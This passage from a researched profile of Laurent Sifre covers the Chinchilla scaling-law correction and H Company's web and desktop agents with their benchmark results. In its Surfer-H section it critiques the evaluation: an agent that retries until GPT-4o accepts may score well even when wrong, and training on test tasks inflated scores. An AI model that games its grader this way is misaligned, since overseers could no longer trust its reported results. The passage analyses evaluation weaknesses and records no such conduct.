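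In the published version, rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 overstated the loss due to limited data by about 13% for a typical run. More seriously, the fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. As a result, the original formula gave about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, close to the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The paper had also given a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent $a$. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

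Borgeaud replied publicly and confirmed the cause. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have added them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early.

The correction strengthened the main finding, because the new fit also gives about 20 tokens per parameter and all three methods now agree. By the new fit's constants, Chinchilla's limited size and limited data each added about 0.08 to its loss. But the ratio is less certain for much larger models. At $10^{26}$ operations or more, the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

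### Why small models now train on more data

The rule of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers train small models on far more data than the rule calls for because small models are cheaper to run.

The corrected formula implies that a model half the size of the 91-billion-parameter one above would have to train on about 4.8 trillion tokens, or 105 per parameter, to reach the same loss. That takes about 31% more training compute, but the smaller model then needs only half as many operations for every token it processes or generates. After about 3.4 trillion tokens of use, the compute saved equals the extra training compute, so the smaller model is the better choice for anyone who expects heavier use than that.

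### Scaling research in 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the original analysis and found its guidance sound. The methods have drawn more criticism. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which examines how quite different scaling laws can fit the same data, cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the fixed-budget parabolas. *Skaling* (2026) links the size and data terms, which Chinchilla's formula adds separately. On one set of training runs, this change cut the prediction error from 0.77 to 0.41 within the range of the fitted data, and from 1.48 to 0.47 for larger models.

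Another weakness is that the formula ignores the quality of tokens. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer model designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were small, each using at most $10^{19}$ operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, but they suggest that a fixed number of tokens per parameter cannot suit every dataset.

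Developers seldom publish the losses of their largest models, but OpenAI did so in November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should use loss as a shared measure when they set safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. They found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

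Chinchilla's formula would not predict this sudden acceleration from steady growth in compute. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the terms for size and data shrink by a smaller amount each time. Either OpenAI used far more compute, it improved its methods or data, or its measurement was misleading. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, favours a mixture of the first two, suggesting that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and spare computing capacity at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the measurement may be wrong, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which doubts this but notes that the test text was a small sample. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. That chart would help to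 separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

Loss also predicts a finished model's ability less well than it did in 2022, because developers now follow pretraining with extensive reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. Kaplan, whose 2020 advice Chinchilla overturned, is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing safety limits on it.

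### Sifre's part

Sifre was listed 37th of about 80 authors on Gopher, but last of 28 on RETRO and last of 22 on Chinchilla. In machine learning, the last author is often a senior researcher who guided the work.

Chinchilla's author list also marks Sifre as an equal contributor with Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and Arthur Mensch, and the paper lists the same four as contacts for feedback on the model. This is strong evidence that he was one of its main authors, though the mark does not show who designed the experiments, ran them or did the analysis. The other three were also RETRO's first three authors, so the four had already worked together. Mensch later co-founded Mistral AI, another Paris startup. Karen Simonyan and Oriol Vinyals, who had worked with Sifre on DeepMind's game-playing programs, were authors on all three language-model papers.

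H Company's profile on Welcome to the Jungle also credits Sifre with work on Gemma and Gemini, two later families of Google models. This is much weaker evidence than the Chinchilla author list, because the profile comes from the company he co-founded and doesn't specify which versions he worked on or what he did. His earlier research did influence Gemini indirectly, since Besiroglu and colleagues report that Chinchilla's findings informed how Google scaled those models.

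## What has he done at H Company, and what is his role now?

H Company builds computer-use agents, AI systems that operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Sifre left Google in early 2024 to co-found the company, according to Slush, and became its chief technology officer. By July 2026 Pierre-Louis Cedoz had that title, and none of the sources found for this report describes Sifre's later role.

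### Founding, funding and departures

Sifre had four co-founders: Charles Kantor, from Stanford University, and Karl Tuyls, Daan Wierstra and Julien Perolat, who, like Sifre, came from DeepMind. Goodwin's *The “H” company raises $220 million* (2024), a press release from a law firm that advised the startup, dates the founding to the end of 2023, while Berthelot's *French AI startup backed by Arnault plans to raise more funds* (2024) dates it to 2024. Both may be roughly right, because the company seems to have taken shape while some of its founders were still leaving DeepMind. The Express Tribune's *Google DeepMind scientists in talks to leave and form AI startup* reports that Sifre and Tuyls had given notice there and were discussing funding of more than €200 million with investors for the new company, then called Holistic.

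In May 2024 H Company announced a seed round, a startup's first large investment, of $220 million. The investors included the venture capital firm Accel, Amazon, Samsung, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the French billionaires Bernard Arnault and Xavier Niel. The company had about 25 staff and no product. Fritjofsson (2024), writing for the venture capital firm Creandum, listed the founders' posts, with Kantor as chief executive, Sifre as chief technology officer, Tuyls as head of research operations, Perolat as head of multi-agent work, and Wierstra soon to join as chief scientist. The company planned to train specialised agents, sometimes in games, and have them work together and learn from one another.

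Three of the five founders left within months. On 23 August 2024 the company announced that Tuyls, Wierstra and Perolat were leaving over "operational differences" and that Kantor and Sifre would lead it, according to PYMNTS's *3 Co-Founders Leave French AI Startup H Amid ‘Operational Differences’*. Gautier Cloix, who later became chief executive, said the departed founders had wanted to do more theoretical research. This is the company's account, and Cloix had not yet joined when the three left.

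The company released its first product, Runner H, for testing in November 2024. Runner H was an agent that could browse websites and carry out tasks for businesses. *What is H?*, by Davies, puts the company's language model at about 2 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 had, which made it cheaper to run. In June 2025 the company launched three products: a new Runner H, the web agent Surfer H, and Tester H, mainly for testing software. *France's H Company releases 3 new agentic models it hopes will be*, also by Davies, reports Kantor's promise that people would keep the final say. For example, an agent could draft an email, but only a person could send it.

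Cloix replaced Kantor as chief executive soon after this launch. Kantor and Sifre announced the change in H Company's *Governance Update* (2025), dated 11 June. Cloix had run the French business of Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Sifre stayed on as chief technology officer, and Kantor remained a shareholder. The chief operating officer, Mike Benchimol, also left after ten months, and Sifted noted that Sifre was now the only co-founder still working at the company. Jones (2025) confirmed this on 9 July in *After founders flee hot French AI startup, new CEO wants to steady*. Cloix told a conference in Paris that the company would spend the rest of the year on two or three large customers and adapt its agents to their needs.

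### How Surfer-H works

The company's main research paper from this period is *Surfer-H Meets Holo1*, published in June 2025. It describes Surfer-H, the web agent, and Holo1, a family of models for running it. Many earlier web agents read a page's underlying code, but Surfer-H uses only screenshots. Its three modules, called the policy, the localizer and the validator, share a memory.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest hotel in Lyon on a certain night. The policy proposes the next move, as the policy network did in AlphaGo. Here it is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. At each step it outputs some brief reasoning, a note if the page contains something useful, and one action:

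$$\pi(q, m_t) \rightarrow (r_t, n_t, a_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $q$ is the user's task and $m_t$ is the memory at step $t$, while $r_t$, $n_t$ and $a_t$ are the new reasoning, note and action. The agent can only click, type, scroll, wait, refresh, open an address, go back or answer. The memory contains the earlier reasoning, notes and actions as text, but only the latest few screenshots. A price from an earlier page therefore has to be in the notes for the agent to use it later.

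To click on something, the agent needs its exact position. The policy only describes the target in words, such as "the search button", and the localizer converts this description into coordinates on the screenshot. The browser then carries out the click, a new screenshot enters the memory, and the cycle repeats.

When the policy produces an answer, the validator $V$ checks it against the task and the recent screenshots:

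$$V(q,\ \text{answer},\ \text{screenshots}) \rightarrow (\text{success},\ \text{explanation}).$$

If the check succeeds, the user gets the answer. If it fails, the explanation goes into the memory and the agent tries again. In the company's tests, the agent had up to ten attempts per task and up to 30 steps per attempt.

### Training and testing Holo1

Many vision-language models can fill the three roles. In *Surfer-H Meets Holo1*, Andreux, Baldas Skuk and colleagues (2025) made Holo1 by further training Qwen2.5-VL, an open Chinese model. They released versions with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, both with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

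The additional training used 31.5 billion tokens of data. About half of it taught the models to locate buttons, links and other elements on a screen, mostly with examples from 4 million web pages. Another third covered harder visual tasks, such as listing every clickable element on a page or reading charts and tables. The remaining 17% came from the agent's own runs and from examples of how to check answers. The team kept only the successful runs and trained the models to imitate them. (Davies's article on the June launch describes the training data as entirely synthetic, but crawled web pages were the largest single source.)

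The training made the models better at clicking in the right place. Averaged over seven sets of screenshots, Holo1-7B did so 76.2% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the Qwen model of the same size.

The team tested the whole agent on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks such as looking up information or comparing products on popular websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each final answer three times, and the team used the majority verdict.

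| Policy | Validator | Attempts allowed | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | 10 | 78.2% | $0.20 |
| Holo1-7B, trained without WebVoyager runs | GPT-4o | 10 | 87.7% | not given |
| Holo1-7B | GPT-4o | 1 | 69.6% | $0.05 |
| Holo1-7B | GPT-4o | 10 | 92.2% | $0.13 |
| Holo1-7B | Holo1-7B | 10 | 80.4% | $0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 10 | 92.0% | $0.54 |

The company advertised the 92.2% result, which matched GPT-4.1 at about a quarter of the cost. But Holo1's training data included successful runs on the WebVoyager test tasks. When the team left those runs out, the score fell to 87.7%. Training on the test tasks therefore accounts for 4.5 of the 14 points that Holo1-7B gained over Qwen. The other 9.5 points did not depend on those runs, although the team modeled the remaining 15,000 training tasks, on 330 websites, on WebVoyager's style.

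Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o both decided during a run whether the agent should try again and graded the result afterwards. An agent that keeps trying until GPT-4o accepts its answer is likely to get a good grade from GPT-4o, even when the answer is wrong. When Holo1-7B replaced GPT-4o as the validator, the score dropped to 80.4%. Andreux and colleagues suggest that checking answers may be harder than choosing actions and may require a larger model. Part of the drop could also be because GPT-4o was no longer grading answers it had already accepted.

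Comparisons with other companies' agents are even less exact, because their published scores are from earlier dates, when the websites and the grading were somewhat different. OpenAI's Operator had scored 87.0%, Google's Project Mariner 83.5% and Browser Use 89.1%.

For the paper's one safety test, the team ran the models on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech, and counted how many responses were toxic. The rate for the 3-billion-parameter model was 2.1%, down from 3.7% for the Qwen model it came from. For the 7-billion-parameter model it was 1.5%, up from 0.5%. Andreux and colleagues concluded that training had preserved the original models' safety well, which is generous given that the larger model's rate tripled. ToxiGen also tests only what a model writes, not whether an agent might buy the wrong item, delete a file or follow malicious instructions on a web page.

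### Surfer 2

In October 2025 the company extended its agent from web browsers to desktop computers and phones. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) kept the basic cycle of Surfer-H and added an orchestrator, a model that breaks a long task into smaller goals and makes a new plan when one fails. The agent used the orchestrator for web tasks but not on desktops or phones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Success on one attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
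|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 590 on public websites | 97.1% | 100% (10 attempts) |
| WebArena | 812 on privately hosted websites | 69.6% | 84.9% (10 attempts) |
| OSWorld | 369 in desktop programs | 60.1% | 77.0% (10 attempts) |
| AndroidWorld | 116 in phone apps | 87.1% | 93.1% (3 attempts) |

The WebVoyager score is not directly comparable with Surfer-H's 92.2%. Changes to live websites can make tasks impossible, so the team used another developer's reduced set of 590 tasks instead of the original 643.

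The last column counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This shows what the agent can do, but a user would still have to work out which attempt was right. This way of counting matters most for OSWorld, where people score 72.4%. Surfer 2 scored well below that with one attempt and 72.0% with five, so the paper's statement that it exceeded human performance depends on giving it ten attempts.

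Most of the models inside Surfer 2 came from other companies. OpenAI's o3 did the planning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions in three of the four benchmarks, and o3 or GPT-4.1 checked the results. H Company supplied the localizer, Holo1.5. Replacing it with UI-TARS, a rival model, lowered the score by 2.4 points on WebVoyager, 3.2 on OSWorld and 5.2 on AndroidWorld. About half of the OSWorld difference disappeared when the team used a version of Holo1.5 closer in size to UI-TARS.

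Those models were expensive. The orchestrator alone could cost $1 to $5 on a complex task, compared with 13 cents for an average Surfer-H task. Small changes in the wording of instructions also changed accuracy by 5 to 10%. Andreux and colleagues planned to replace the large general models with smaller specialised ones.

Sifre is an author of both papers, but they list authors alphabetically and do not describe individual contributions. Each list also includes the chief executive at the time, who was Kantor in June and Cloix in October. Sifre's authorship shows that he was part of the effort, but not that he designed the agents or trained the models.

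### Later Holo models

H Company carried out its plan for specialised models over the following year. It designed Holo2 to work with Surfer 2, and announced a much stronger model, Holo3, on 31 March 2026. According to H Company's *Holo3* (2026), the largest version scored 78.85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised form of the desktop benchmark, and the company called this score a new record. That version has 122 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion at a time, which keeps its running costs down. A smaller version with open weights scored 77.8%.

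Holo3 was trained partly by reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces. Coding agents built imitation business websites, along with tasks and programs to check whether a model had completed them. These checks can provide a more reliable training signal than another model's judgment of an answer, which was the method used for Holo1's validation data. One of the harder tasks in the company's own tests was to read equipment prices from a PDF, compare them with each employee's remaining budget and email each employee an approval or a refusal.

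According to H Company, the Holo3.1 update raised the smaller model's score on AndroidWorld from 67% to 79.3%. Theillard (2026) announced the next generation, *Holo4*, on 28 September 2026. H Company offers it with open weights in two sizes, 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. The Holo3 announcement does not name Sifre, and there is no firm basis for crediting him with work on Holo4.

### His role since January 2026

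Slush listed Sifre as H Company's chief technology officer for its 2025 conference. In January 2026, the company's profile on Welcome to the Jungle still gave him that title and listed Cedoz as research team lead. The profile is undated, so it may already have been out of date.

Cedoz studied at École Polytechnique and Stanford and worked at DeepMind before joining H Company as a founding research lead. VivaTech's *Pierre-Louis CEDOZ*, a speaker page for a Paris technology fair, listed him as "Head of Modeling" in March 2026. By July his profile on Sched, a site for conference programmes, listed him as chief technology officer, in charge of developing the Holo models. In August WeAreDevelopers' *Pierre-Louis Cedoz* gave the same title. He therefore probably became chief technology officer between March and July, although conference pages don't show exactly when someone started a job.

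Cloix has remained chief executive throughout. Sifted's *Gautier Cloix* listed him in that post in July 2026, and Boero's *Le Français H Company laisse son IA prendre la main sur l'écran* (2026) described him as the company's head on 7 December.

No report was found of Sifre leaving H Company, changing title there or joining another employer, though he may have left or moved to a different position. The only public statement found from his time at the company is the joint announcement of Cloix's appointment, which does not clarify his current role. No recording of his Slush talk was found, nor any interview in which he discusses agents, open models or the risks of AI.
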